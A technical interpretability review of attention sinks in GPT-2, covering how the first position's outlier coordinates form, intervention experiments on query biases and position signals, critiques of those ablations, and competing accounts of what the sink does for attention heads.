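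The formula leaves out the centring and the gain that LayerNorm applies before the key matrix. The gain could in principle weaken the alignment by shrinking one of the three coordinates. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the source-agnostic shift on the real normalised vectors, so it includes both steps, and it is also much larger at position 1.

The second test looks at single coordinates. For each head and each coordinate $d$, it computes

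$$\gamma_h[d]=\left|\,b_{Q,h}\cdot W_{k,h}[d]\,\right|$$

where $W_{k,h}[d]$ is the list of 64 numbers that coordinate $d$ contributes to the key per unit of its value. A large $\gamma_h[d]$ means that a change in coordinate $d$ moves the source-agnostic shift a lot, either up or down. The three outlier coordinates give 288 values over 96 heads, and the remaining 765 give 73,440. The 288 values are systematically larger, and the highest ones lie well beyond the range of all the others.

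So the query bias is most sensitive to the same coordinates in which $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ is huge. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only three of 768 coordinates are involved and the pattern holds in almost every layer. Because $\gamma$ is an absolute value, the second test can't show whether a coordinate raises or lowers the score. The first test shows this for the EPE as a whole, but not for each coordinate.

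Ran-Milo and colleagues call this match co-adaptation. They studied only the finished model, so their results don't show whether the large coordinates came first and the query biases adjusted to them, or the reverse.

### How coordinate 447 reaches 3,000

Dial studied the same vector by starting with the largest value at the first position, in coordinate 447, and following it through the model to see where it grew. He recorded the coordinate's value after each attention part and each MLP, using a short sentence with GPT-2's end-of-text token in front. Most of the growth towards 3,000 happened in the MLP in the layer he labels 2.

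The output of an MLP in this coordinate is a weighted sum over its 3,072 hidden units:

$$m_{447}=\sum_{n=1}^{3072}a_n\,W_{\text{out}}[n,447]+b_{\text{out}}[447]$$

Here $a_n$ is the activity of hidden unit $n$ after the nonlinear function. Dial found that only a few hidden units are strongly active at the first position, and that their output weights to coordinate 447 are large and have the right sign. The large sum therefore comes mainly from these units rather than from thousands of small contributions. The output bias has the same sign as their contributions. Because training penalises large weights, he takes their presence as a sign of strong pressure to make the coordinate bigger.

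An MLP uses the same weights at every position, but only the first position needs the huge value. He noticed that, as a side effect, these weights also raised coordinate 447 at positions 5 and 9 of his count, though to nowhere near 3,000.

Because an MLP uses the same weights at every position, one that adds thousands at position 1 and very little elsewhere must receive an input vector that already distinguishes position 1. The distinguishing feature could be what remains of $p_1$ after the first layer, or it could be that position 1 is the only position where attention has mixed in no other token. Swapping the position signals of two positions can separate these explanations. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the EPE, the first position lost most of its sink.

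#### The scaling test

Dial's small changes to coordinate 447, described earlier, connect it to attention. He changed the coordinate in steps of 0.1 after normalisation, because changing it before LayerNorm would also change the mean and the divisor, and therefore every other coordinate. If the normalised value is about 28, as estimated earlier, each step changes it by less than half a percent.

The 99.9% agreement he found in layers 5 to 12 covers 96 heads and about a dozen later tokens, or roughly a thousand cases with perhaps one exception. This consistency is striking, but it only shows the direction of the effect. The effect could be tiny in every case, so we can't infer from the agreement how much of the sink would remain without the coordinate.

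The test complements the measurement of $\gamma$. Ran-Milo and colleagues multiplied the key weights by the query bias alone and found a large effect of unknown sign. Dial's test uses the complete query, including the part that comes from the text, and shows that the sign is positive almost everywhere. The two sets of results are consistent, at least for coordinate 447.

### Which layer does the work

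The accounts disagree about where the large values arise. Ran-Milo and colleagues centre their explanation on the first layer's MLP and say that later MLPs process the position signal similarly but more weakly. Dial finds the main growth in a later MLP. Baroni and colleagues report that the length of the first position's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in a layer they label 3, and they attribute the jump to attention.

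Part of the disagreement is about how layers are numbered. Dial calls the last of GPT-2 small's 12 layers "layer 11", so he counts from 0 and his layer 2 is the third layer. Baroni and colleagues number their LayerNorms from 0, and if they number layers the same way, their layer 3 is the fourth layer. Their layer 3 is also in a different model, GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

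| Source | Model | Layer, counted from 1 | What the source measured | Part credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 1 | direction of the position signal and relative outliers | MLP |
| Dial | GPT-2 small | 3 | coordinate 447, up to about 3,000 | MLP |
| Baroni and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | probably 4 | length of the whole vector, from about 500 to 3,600 | attention |

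For GPT-2 small, the remaining conflict is smaller than it looks. Cosine similarities ignore length, and the rule that selected the three coordinates is relative, so the measurements by Ran-Milo and colleagues provide little evidence of when the coordinates reach their full size. Dial measured when they do, but didn't separate $p_1$'s contribution from the token's. We would expect both sets of results if the first layer's MLP creates a small version of the pattern and the third layer's MLP enlarges it.

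The claim that later MLPs act more weakly is harder to reconcile with Dial's trace. Ran-Milo and colleagues give no numbers for it. They may mean that later MLPs respond weakly to the position vector itself, in which case those MLPs could still respond strongly to the vector that the first two layers produce from it. If they mean that later MLPs add less to coordinate 447 when the model runs, Dial's trace contradicts them.

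An older set of measurements supports Dial's timing. Timkey and van Schijndel ran the 12-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and measured the distances between randomly chosen pairs of token vectors after each layer. When they removed the three coordinates with the highest variance, the other 765 explained 97.5% of the variation in distance after the first layer, 78.3% after the second, 25.7% after the third and 20.0% after the fourth. Their inputs had 128 tokens, so only about one pair in 64 included a first position, but a distance in the thousands is enough for those few pairs to dominate the variation. If the three coordinates are the same ones, they were already growing in the second layer and dominated the distances by the third.

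The same study shows that the vector at position 1 comes to depend very little on which token is there. From the output of the second layer to that of the eleventh, the vectors of any two tokens at this position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 at other positions. The average exceeds 0.99 only from the second layer on, which is consistent with the similarity of 0.76 that Ran-Milo and colleagues found for the complete first layer, where the token still seems to have a noticeable influence.

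The third layer's MLP comes after that layer's attention, so the heads of layer 4 are the first to receive the enlarged vector. This is also consistent with sinks being weaker in layers 1 to 3.

In GPT-2, the huge values don't appear until the third layer. Sun and colleagues suggest that a few ordinary layers at the start let later positions collect the first token's meaning by attention before the huge values make it unreadable. This hypothesis would explain why many other models also show a delay. The values appear after layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B.

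#### Seed and amplifier in other models

Work on other models has found comparable sudden growth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that one or two early layers, which it calls "step-up blocks", introduce massive activations. One or a few late layers then cancel these activations by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the main source of the massive activations is the MLP of one layer, and the normalisation before it regulates how large they become.

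LayerNorm makes such an amplifier plausible. It scales its inputs to the same length, so the next MLP responds to the pattern's share of the vector rather than its absolute size. A small seed can therefore trigger a very large output if it makes up a large part of the vector.

After that, the residual stream only has to carry the result forward. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested this by removing the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Massive activations still emerged in early layers but mostly did not spread to later ones. The study included a GPT model trained on Shakespeare, but the finding doesn't rest on that model alone.

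An early seed that a later layer amplifies thus fits both accounts of GPT-2 small. It is also compatible with the result for GPT-2 medium, where the vector already has a length of about 500 before the jump and then grows sevenfold. But nobody has shown that the first layer's MLP produces that initial length, and the GPT-2 medium result attributes the growth to attention, whereas Dial attributes it to an MLP. Still, at position 1 every attention weight is one, so attention multiplies the position's own normalised vector by fixed matrices and adds a constant. If the entries in those matrices are large enough, this could enlarge a coordinate as well as an MLP could. The two model sizes may have learned different amplifiers.

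A fairly simple way to test the idea in GPT-2 small would be to switch off only the first layer's MLP at position 1 and record coordinates 138, 378 and 447 after each later layer. If the third layer's MLP still produces values in the thousands, it doesn't depend on the seed. Ran-Milo and colleagues switched off all the MLPs at once, so their result shows that the sink depends on MLPs, but not which ones.

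## Testing the proposed circuit by intervention

The evidence so far is mostly that the proposed circuit's three parts (the first layer's MLP, the key matrices and the query bias) match in the trained weights, but they could match without affecting attention much. To measure their effect, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part at a time while the model ran and recomputed BOS-attention on the same 300 inputs.

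### The results

An even spread of attention would still give position 1 about 0.034, so BOS-attention would be above zero even in a model without a sink. The unmodified model's BOS-attention is 0.563, which is 0.529 above the even-spread value. The third column of the table gives the share of this excess that remains after each change, and the last column gives the change in the log-odds, $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. In a single head, the change in log-odds equals the change in position 1's lead over the other scores, after the division by 8.

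| Change to the model | BOS-attention | Excess left | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 ± 0.004 | 100% | 0 |
| Query bias set to zero in every layer | 0.251 ± 0.003 | 41% | −1.35 |
| $p_1$ replaced by $p_2$ at position 1 | 0.017 ± 0.001 | −3% | −4.31 |
| EPE swapped between positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 ± 0.002 | 0% | −3.57 |
| Raw position vectors swapped in the same way | 0.557 ± 0.006 | 99% | −0.02 |
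| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 ± 0.004 | 100% | −0.01 |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 ± 0.009 | 47% | −1.18 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 ± 0.015 | 12% | −2.46 |
| Coordinates 138, 378 and 447 cut out of the keys | 0.367 ± 0.004 | 63% | −0.80 |
| Three random coordinates cut out of the keys | 0.563 ± 0.004 | 100% | 0 |

The ± figures are two standard errors and reflect differences between inputs. Since there is only one model, they don't indicate how much the results would vary between training runs. The paper gives each result as a percentage of 0.563, which makes the EPE swap look slightly incomplete, at 6.2%, but the swap removes all of the excess over an even spread.

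### The position vector and the first token

Two of the changes separate the effect of the first token from that of its position. Zeroing the token's embedding leaves BOS-attention at 0.561. Keeping the token but replacing $p_1$ with $p_2$ lowers BOS-attention to 0.017. This swap still gives the model a real token and a real position vector of normal size, so it is one of the least disruptive changes in the table, and its result is probably the most convincing.

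It also helps explain why the third layer's MLP enlarges coordinate 447 so much at position 1 and not elsewhere. After the replacement, position 1 still attends only to itself, but the sink is gone, so attending only to itself isn't enough to produce the sink.

The BOS-attention of 0.017 is half of what position 1 would receive if attention were spread evenly. GPT-2's heads may attend more to recent tokens once the sink is gone. Another possibility is that a different position became the sink. If that position took 56% of the attention and the rest were spread evenly, position 1 would receive about 0.015, close to the observed value. BOS-attention alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

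Removing the position vectors at all 40 positions leaves an average sink of 0.099, with a much wider error than in the other tests. If the error comes from the spread over the 300 inputs, the standard deviation between inputs is about 0.13, which is larger than the average, so some inputs probably keep a sizeable sink while most have almost none. Without position vectors, only token identity and the causal mask distinguish one position from another, so the result may depend on which token comes first.

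This test removes position vectors from a model that learned to use them. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a GPT-2 model trained without position vectors from the start. After a fairly short training run, that model gave 10% of all attention to the first token, compared with 17% in an equally trained model that had position vectors. A sink can therefore form without them, so the test shows only what the finished GPT-2 relies on.

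### Swapping the position signal

Replacing $p_1$ shows where the sink starts but not which later vector carries it. For that, Ran-Milo and colleagues edited the output of the first layer's MLP. Call this output $m_1$ at position 1 and $m_2$ at position 2, and let $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ be $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ and $\mathrm{EPE}_2$ scaled to length 1. The procedure first measures how much of $m_1$ lies along $\hat u_1$, and then moves that amount:

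$$\alpha=m_1\cdot\hat u_1$$

$$m_1\leftarrow m_1-\alpha\,\hat u_1+\alpha\,\hat u_2,\qquad m_2\leftarrow m_2+\alpha\,\hat u_1-\alpha\,\hat u_2$$

Position 1 loses its own signal and gets one in position 2's direction, while the reverse happens at position 2. BOS-attention falls to 0.035, and swapping position 1 with a position other than 2 gives qualitatively the same result. The edit changes only what the MLP adds, so $p_1$ stays in the residual stream at position 1, but this evidently isn't enough to keep the sink.

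The procedure uses the same $\alpha$ at both positions, so it isn't quite an exchange. Suppose $\hat u_1=(1,0)$, $\hat u_2=(0,1)$, $m_1=(10,1)$ and $m_2=(0.5,2)$. Then $\alpha=10$, and the procedure gives $m_1=(0,11)$ and $m_2=(10.5,-8)$. Exchanging the actual signals would give $(0,3)$ and $(10.5,0)$. The published procedure keeps the size of the moved component constant, as stated in the paper, but it gives position 1 an oversized version of position 2's signal.

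That could affect the result, because keys built from the later positions' EPEs point away from the query bias. An oversized signal of that kind may push attention away from position 1, and the 0.035 would then combine this effect with that of losing the original signal, which attracted attention there. Subtracting $\alpha\,\hat u_1$ from $m_1$ without adding anything would isolate the effect of the loss.

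#### The control with raw position vectors

The control repeats the procedure with $p_1$ and $p_2$ in place of the two EPEs, and BOS-attention stays at 0.557. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that later layers depend on the signal processed by the MLP rather than the raw position vector.

The control is too weak to support this. It edits the same MLP output, so the size of the edit depends on how much of $m_1$ lies along $p_1$. If little of it does, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the edit changes almost nothing. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude, so an $m_1$ of length 100 would give an $\alpha$ of only 3.6. The paper doesn't report $\alpha$ for either swap. The control also doesn't edit the raw $p_1$ in the residual stream, where later layers could read it.

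A better control would subtract $p_1$ from the residual stream at position 1 after the first layer and add $p_2$. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a similar test for token embeddings in GPT-2 small. Deleting the raw token embedding from the stream just after the first layer's MLP changed the average loss on 3,000 documents from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers seem to need only the processed version. The same may well be true of position vectors, which the test didn't cover.

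Another option is to swap the vectors before the first layer, so that the MLP processes the swapped versions. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) does this for two words in an acronym task and checks whether a head in the ninth layer attends to different letters. The test with $p_2$ at position 1 is half of such a swap.

#### Whether the sink moves

According to the paper, transplanting the signal moves the sink to the new position. However, the table shows only the attention to position 1, which would fall whether the sink moved to position 2 or disappeared. The paper also includes attention maps for all ten conditions, averaged over heads, but they cover a single sentence, and the caption describes only the first column.

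The missing number also affects how to interpret the 0.035. If position 2 now receives 56% of the attention, spreading the rest evenly would again give position 1 about 0.015. The measured 0.035 is more than twice that, so a small part of the original sink would remain. If no new sink has formed, position 1 has become an ordinary position.

The sink may not transfer completely, because after the swap position 2 still has $p_2$ in its residual stream and, unlike position 1, can collect information from another token. If the average attention to position 2, measured in the same way as BOS attention, were near 0.56, that would show that the EPE is enough to create a sink anywhere. A much lower value would mean that the sink also needs something that only position 1 has. The code is public, and adding this measurement would take a few lines.

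### Skipping the MLPs

With all 12 MLPs skipped, BOS-attention is 0.283, so about half of the excess remains. This number is hard to interpret because the test damages the whole model. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) heavily compressed one of GPT-2 small's 468 weight matrices, the one that feeds the hidden units of the first layer's MLP. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 23.0 to 459,927, while guessing uniformly from the whole vocabulary would give 50,257. They note that their simple compression method inflates the figures, but skipping an MLP is more drastic than compressing one of its matrices.

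Interventions do the most damage in the layers that probably build the first position's vector. Compressing the same matrix still raised perplexity by more than 1,000 in the third layer, but by less than 4 in the fourth. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports that removing the last layer's MLP raised perplexity only from 32.3 to 37.7.

The 0.283 is also hard to reconcile with the swap. If the sink depended entirely on what the first MLP adds, removing the MLP's output should remove the sink as thoroughly as swapping the EPE does. The oversized signal from position 2 may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that without any MLP outputs, $p_1$ makes up a larger share of the vector at position 1 and LayerNorm scales it up, so the raw $p_1$ attracts attention directly. The later layers may also behave more or less arbitrarily on vectors so unlike those in training.

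A narrower test would remove the MLP's output at position 1 only, in a single layer, and leave every other token alone. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did this in several newer models, so that the vector at the first position becomes

$$r_1^{(l+1)}=r_1^{(l)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(r_1^{(l)})$$

In LLaMA3-8B, doing this in the first layer reduced the sink rate from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero, and the first position's vector stayed within twice the length of the others. Some models, such as Pythia 410M, develop massive activations in more than one stage, and removing only one stage partly undid the compression of the token vectors that accompanies them. GPT-2 small also seems to have two stages, in the first and third layers, so it would make sense to remove each separately and then both together.

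### The query bias and the three coordinates

Setting the query bias to zero in every layer reduces BOS-attention to 0.251. The odds of attention going to position 1 drop from about 1.3:1 to about 1:3, a fall of 1.35 in log-odds. Before attention scores are divided by 8, this is a loss of about 11 points from position 1's lead over the other positions, which the earlier estimate put at roughly 29. With the remaining 18 points, position 1 still gets more than seven times an even share of attention.

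This conversion treats the average as if it described a typical head. The average would be the same if 59% of the heads lost their sink completely and 41% kept theirs unchanged. In that case, the query bias would fully explain the sink in some heads and be irrelevant in others, rather than supplying about a third of the lead in every head. Results for individual heads would show which description is closer.

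Part of the remaining sink may come from $cW_q$, the constant that LayerNorm's offset adds to every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues used the original Hugging Face checkpoint. If they edited its own $b_Q$, they left $cW_q$ in place. Any sink that remained after zeroing the sum $b_Q+cW_q$ would have to come from the rest of the score, including what the attending tokens have in common.

Removing coordinates 138, 378 and 447 from the keys has a smaller effect. For each coordinate, the test zeroes the 64 weights that carry it into each head's key, and BOS-attention falls to 0.367. One might expect a larger drop, because these coordinates hold nearly all of the first position's normalised vector. Without them, the part of that position's key that depends on the vector is close to zero. The position's attention score is then also close to zero, apart from terms that are equal at every position.

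A position whose key is close to zero can still attract attention if the other positions have negative scores. This seems plausible for GPT-2, given the directions of the later keys in Dial's plots. For position 1 to get a weight of 0.367 against about 30 other positions with equal scores, those scores would have to be about 22 lower than its own before the division by 8.

This would also explain why zeroing the query bias has a larger effect than cutting out the three coordinates. The bias seems to raise the score of position 1 and lower the scores of the others, so zeroing it removes both effects, while cutting out the coordinates mainly removes the boost to position 1. Neither paper tests this explanation, but one could test it by replacing the first position's key with the constant part that all keys share. If BOS-attention stays near 0.367, the empty key accounts for the remaining attention.

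Cutting out three random coordinates leaves BOS-attention at 0.563, so the effect depends on which coordinates are cut. However, this control is fairly easy to pass because a typical coordinate is close to zero at position 1, so its weights have little effect there. A more informative control would cut out the three coordinates to which the query bias is next most sensitive, or the three with the next largest values in $\mathrm{EPE}_1$.

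### Vectors that the model never produces

Several of these tests replace values in the model with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, because nothing in training makes it neutral. Researchers often replace a component's output with its average over many inputs or with its output on a different input. Neither works for the query bias, which is the same for every input and so would not change. Researchers could instead scale the bias down in steps or remove only the part that points toward the first position's key.

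The choice of replacement can change a result considerably. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads by how much they contribute to identifying indirect objects. A ranking based on deleting one head at a time scored 0.603 when the deleted head was replaced with zeros and 0.753 when it was replaced with averages. A method designed to find backup heads, which take over when another head fails, scored at least 0.941 with every replacement. The sink tests all change one part at a time, so they could understate the importance of a part that has a backup.

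In larger deletions, replacing values with zeros can wipe out the behaviour under study. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing 71% to 95% of the connections in models with at least 410 million parameters reduced accuracy to below 0.4%. When averages were used instead of zeros, accuracy across the models was between 14% and 68%. Skipping all of GPT-2's MLPs is a deletion on a similar scale.

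Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that nonzero replacements can cause the same problem. If the normal vectors fill a disc of radius $r$, then $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are both normal. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc. The EPE swap similarly combines a component from one position with the remainder from another.

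Unusual vectors aren't always a problem. Zeroing the key bias, for example, changes every key in the model but none of the attention weights, so it is harmless for any claim about attention. But Grant and colleagues warn that an unusual vector can activate a pathway that normally plays no part and still produce the expected behaviour. Replacing $p_1$ with $p_2$ seems the least exposed to this risk, and skipping the MLPs seems the most exposed. Dial's small changes to coordinate 447 stayed much closer to normal values.

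### Limits of the evidence

The sink needs each part of the circuit to reach its full strength, but 41% of the excess remains without the query bias and 63% without the three coordinates. Although Ran-Milo and colleagues call each part necessary, they acknowledge this remainder and attribute it to secondary contributors, which they leave to future work.

They also note that they studied one small model at a single checkpoint. In a larger model, the mechanism could be stronger, split into several pathways, or replaced by a different one. They make no claim about whether the sink helps or harms the model.

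The table doesn't include language-modelling quality. A model with a BOS-attention of 0.017 might predict text as well as before or produce nonsense, and the perplexity figures above show how easily a change to GPT-2 can cause the latter. The tests therefore support conclusions about what causes the sink, but finding a good way to remove it requires measuring quality after each intervention.

### Repeating the tests on another checkpoint

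The tests below start with those that are easiest to run and damage the model least, and the early results determine how to set up the later tests. At each step, it makes sense to record each head's attention to every position, along with the loss on the same text.

1. **Measure the unmodified model.** Fix the input length, decide whether to prepend a BOS token, and calculate the even-attention value for that length.
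2. **Separate token from position.** Zero the first token's embedding, then restore it and replace $p_1$ with $p_2$. If only the second change removes the sink, the sink depends on position, as in GPT-2 small. If only the first one does, the remaining steps need to follow the token's signal instead.
3. **Find the outlier coordinates again.** Their indices are specific to a model, and their size can change with further training. When Dial continued training GPT-2 small, the largest value fell from 3,000 to 1,000.
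4. **Remove MLP outputs at position 1 only.** Do this one layer at a time and then in combination, recording the outlier coordinates after each later layer. This shows which MLPs create the signal and which enlarge it.
5. **Delete the EPE component, then swap it.** Report $\alpha$ and the attention to the destination position. As a control, exchange the raw position vectors in the residual stream after the first layer.
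6. **Reduce the query bias.** Scale $b_Q$ to 75%, 50%, 25% and zero, and then zero $b_Q+cW_q$. A smooth decline would be more convincing than a single result at zero.
7. **Cut the outlier coordinates out of the keys.** Compare them with coordinates that have similarly large weights or values as well as with random ones.
8. **Combine the changes.** Zero the full query bias and cut out the outlier coordinates in the same run. If a large sink remains, another pathway is contributing. The per-head records show where to look for it.

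## What GPT-2's heads use the sink for

The query bias and the position signal explain why heads attend to position 1, but not what function this attention serves. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the effect of attending to position 1 depends on the value vector there.

### The off switch

The output of a head at position $i$ can be split into the part that comes from position 1 and the rest:

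$$o_i=\alpha_{i\to1}\,v_1+(1-\alpha_{i\to1})\,\tilde o_i$$

Here $\tilde o_i$ is what the head would output if position 1 didn't exist. If $v_1$ is close to zero, the head's output is $\tilde o_i$ shrunk by a factor of $1-\alpha_{i\to1}$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* treats this factor as a gate and rewrites it as

$$1-\alpha_{i\to1}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(s_{i\to1}/8-\Lambda_i\right)},\qquad \Lambda_i=\ln\sum_{j=2}^{i}\exp\left(s_{i\to j}/8\right)$$

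The gate can open when another position matches the query strongly, which raises $\Lambda_i$, or when the query changes so that position 1 scores lower. In the earlier five-token example, position 1 had a scaled score of 5 and the others 0, which shrinks the head's normal output to 3% of its size. If one of the other positions scores 8 instead, the gate opens to 95%.

This only works if $v_1$ is small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which adds a sink token to language models that generate text by diffusion, derives one direction of this from the triangle inequality: a head that attends mainly to short value vectors has a short output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a converse. If a head gives a position at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, its output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

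$$\|v_1\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink and its output is at most $0.05V$ long, the sink's value can be at most about $0.11V$ long. With 60% on the sink and the same output limit, the sink's value can be up to $0.75V$ long, which is hardly a restriction, because the other values can cancel the sink's contribution.

The best measurement for a GPT-2 model comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024). They studied replications of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds, with a BOS token at the start of the input. In one of the GPT-2 medium models, they multiplied each head's value vector for the BOS token by the head's output matrix. The result is the vector the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to BOS. In the median head, this vector was 19.4 times shorter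 than the average for other tokens.

If a head has the median ratio of 19.4 and puts 90% of its attention on the BOS token, its output is at most about 15% as long as a typical token's contribution. The other tokens account for up to 10% and the BOS token for about 5%. Half of the heads have a smaller ratio, and some of them may never switch off completely.

### Neurons that turn a head down

An off switch is more useful if the model can operate it. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that individual MLP neurons do this, and looked for them with a score computed from the weights. A neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w_n$ to the residual stream. The next layer's query matrix turns that vector into a change in the query, and the change affects the attention score of the BOS token by an amount proportional to

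$$h_n=\frac{w_n}{\|w_n\|}\,W_q\,k_{\text{BOS}}^{\top}$$

A positive $h_n$ suggests that the neuron, when active, increases the head's attention to the BOS token and so reduces the head's output. A negative $h_n$ suggests the opposite. The score is only a heuristic because it ignores the other keys. A neuron that raised every token's attention score by the same amount could have a high $h_n$ without changing any attention weight.

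The paper therefore also tests neurons by path ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution from the input of a single head at a single position and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The main example is neuron 3594 in layer 5 and the first head of layer 6 (L4.3594 and L5.H0 in the paper, which counts from zero). No other neuron in layer 5 scores higher for this head. The test used random tokens from the second half of the input to avoid the inflated attention at early positions. Where the neuron's activation was positive, removing its contribution lowered the head's attention to the BOS token and made the head's output vector longer. The paper gives five more examples of neurons that make heads less or more active.

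Plausibly, the query bias and the shared part of the queries give each head a high baseline of sink attention, and neurons adjust it from token to token. The experiment shows that such neurons can shrink a head's output, but it didn't measure the model's loss, so it doesn't show how much GPT-2's predictions depend on this.

### Switching off induction heads

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, used the sink as a tool to study induction heads in GPT-2 small. These heads continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. They also studied neuron 2378 in layer 12, which makes the model less confident. When they kept this neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during repeated text, the entropy of the model's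 predictions fell by up to 70%.

One experiment tested whether induction heads activate the neuron, using 100 passages of 100 tokens, each repeated to make a 200-token input. The experiment forced selected heads to give all their attention to the first token. The three strongest induction heads were the second and sixth heads of layer 6 and the tenth head of layer 7.

| Heads forced to attend to the first token | Activity of neuron 2378 during the repeat |
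|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 2 | falls significantly |
| Layer 6, head 6, or layer 7, head 10 | changes little |
| Layer 6, head 2, together with the others | falls further, close to its level before the repeat |

When all three heads are made to attend to the first token, the neuron behaves almost as if the text weren't repeating, as we would expect if the sink is the heads' off state. This method avoids a problem with replacing a head's output with zeros, because the later layers still receive an output that the head often produces.

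However, Stolfo and colleagues chose this method because they assumed that attending to the first token switches a head off. Any replacement that removed the information about repetition, even a large constant vector, might have had the same effect on the neuron. The experiment therefore shows that the sink state carries no induction signal, but not that it carries no information at all.

The induction heads that Stolfo and colleagues studied gave more than 0.6 of their attention to the first token on average, so heads with a well-understood job also attend mostly to the sink. The six heads they picked for comparison met the same threshold but had little tendency to attend to the token after an earlier match.

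### A constant bias

Sun and colleagues proposed instead that LLaMA2-7B uses sinks to add a constant vector to the output of attention, which would make the contents of $v_1$ useful. They split the attention output into contributions from sink tokens and from all other tokens, as in the first equation above, and found that the contribution from the sinks was nearly identical at every position and very similar across inputs.

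Their main causal evidence is that LLaMA2-13B needs its massive activations but doesn't need them to vary. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average values left it at 4.88. But massive activations determine the sink's key as well as its value, so zeroing them probably removes the sink itself. Perplexity would then also rise sharply under the off-switch account, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

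Su and colleagues cite another check, in which the sinks' contributions to different tokens had a high cosine similarity in every head with a sink. This would mean little in GPT-2 because it has only one sink. Each contribution is a multiple of the same $v_1$, so the similarity is exactly 1 whatever the sink is for.

GPT-2 may also not need a sink to add a constant, because each head already has a value bias $b_V$. The attention weights sum to one, so this bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the attention goes. If the sink's vector is useful, it must be because its weight $\alpha_{i\to1}$ changes.

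An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, tested this by training GPT-2 models with five versions of attention:

- ordinary attention;
- ordinary attention plus a fixed learned vector;
- ordinary attention plus a learned vector whose size depends on the current token;
- attention with an extra learned key and value inside the softmax;
- ordinary attention multiplied by a factor computed from the input.

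Only the last two prevented the outliers, and only those two can scale down a head's ordinary output. Adding a vector didn't prevent the outliers, even when the vector's size depended on the token. An and colleagues therefore describe the sink as a context-dependent scaling factor, which is another way of describing the off-switch account.

Gu and colleagues reached a similar result from the opposite direction, by giving each head in small LLaMA-style models an extra key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the validation loss was 3.72, the same as with a learned value. When they instead fixed the value to a vector of length 20, the sink rate on the extra key fell from 73% to 1.5%, and a sink formed on the first token again. If the models used the sink mainly to add a vector, learning that vector should have lowered the loss. They seem instead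 to need a key that can take attention while adding almost nothing to the head's output.

Other kinds of sink may still carry information. *Attention Sinks* describes a "catch, tag, release" mechanism in which sinks add a common direction to a group of tokens, and later layers use this tag to find those tokens. Probes could read information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. In GPT-2, the first position can't attend to later text, so the direction of its tag can't depend on the prompt beyond the first token. The amount of the tag that each token receives can still vary, and a later layer could in principle use that variation.

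Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, an image model. Sinks in the first group, mostly in the early and middle layers, had values less than a fifth as long as usual. Replacing these values with zeros had little effect on the model's final representations, but replacing them with ordinary values was disruptive. Sinks in the second group, in deeper layers, had values of normal length and added a shared vector to many image patches, and removing that contribution mattered. GPT-2 medium's median ratio is about one twentieth, so its typical head fits the first group. Running the same replacement test on each GPT-2 head would show whether any belong in the second.

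### Too much mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) explains sinks as a way to limit how much information attention mixes between tokens. Each attention layer adds more mixing, and if a model has too many layers or the input is too long, the vectors at different positions become too similar to be useful. Attending to the first position slows the mixing because that position never receives information from later tokens.

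They derive a bound on how much a small change to the vector at position $i$ can affect the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial r_j^{(L)}}{\partial r_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{i\to k_1\to\cdots\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j\to k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1\to i}$$

The sum runs over all routes information can take from $i$ to $j$. Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for information that stays in the residual stream, and $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change. If every head starts to give 80% of its attention to position 1 while the other weights keep their proportions, a route that moves between tokens in three layers keeps $0.2^3=0.8\%$ of its former weight. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it ignores any changes to them.

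To test the idea, they changed one word in the input to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model when they removed the BOS token, which also removed the sink. But Gemma relies on that token, and removing it may damage the model in other ways. In a small model they had trained with the BOS token always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

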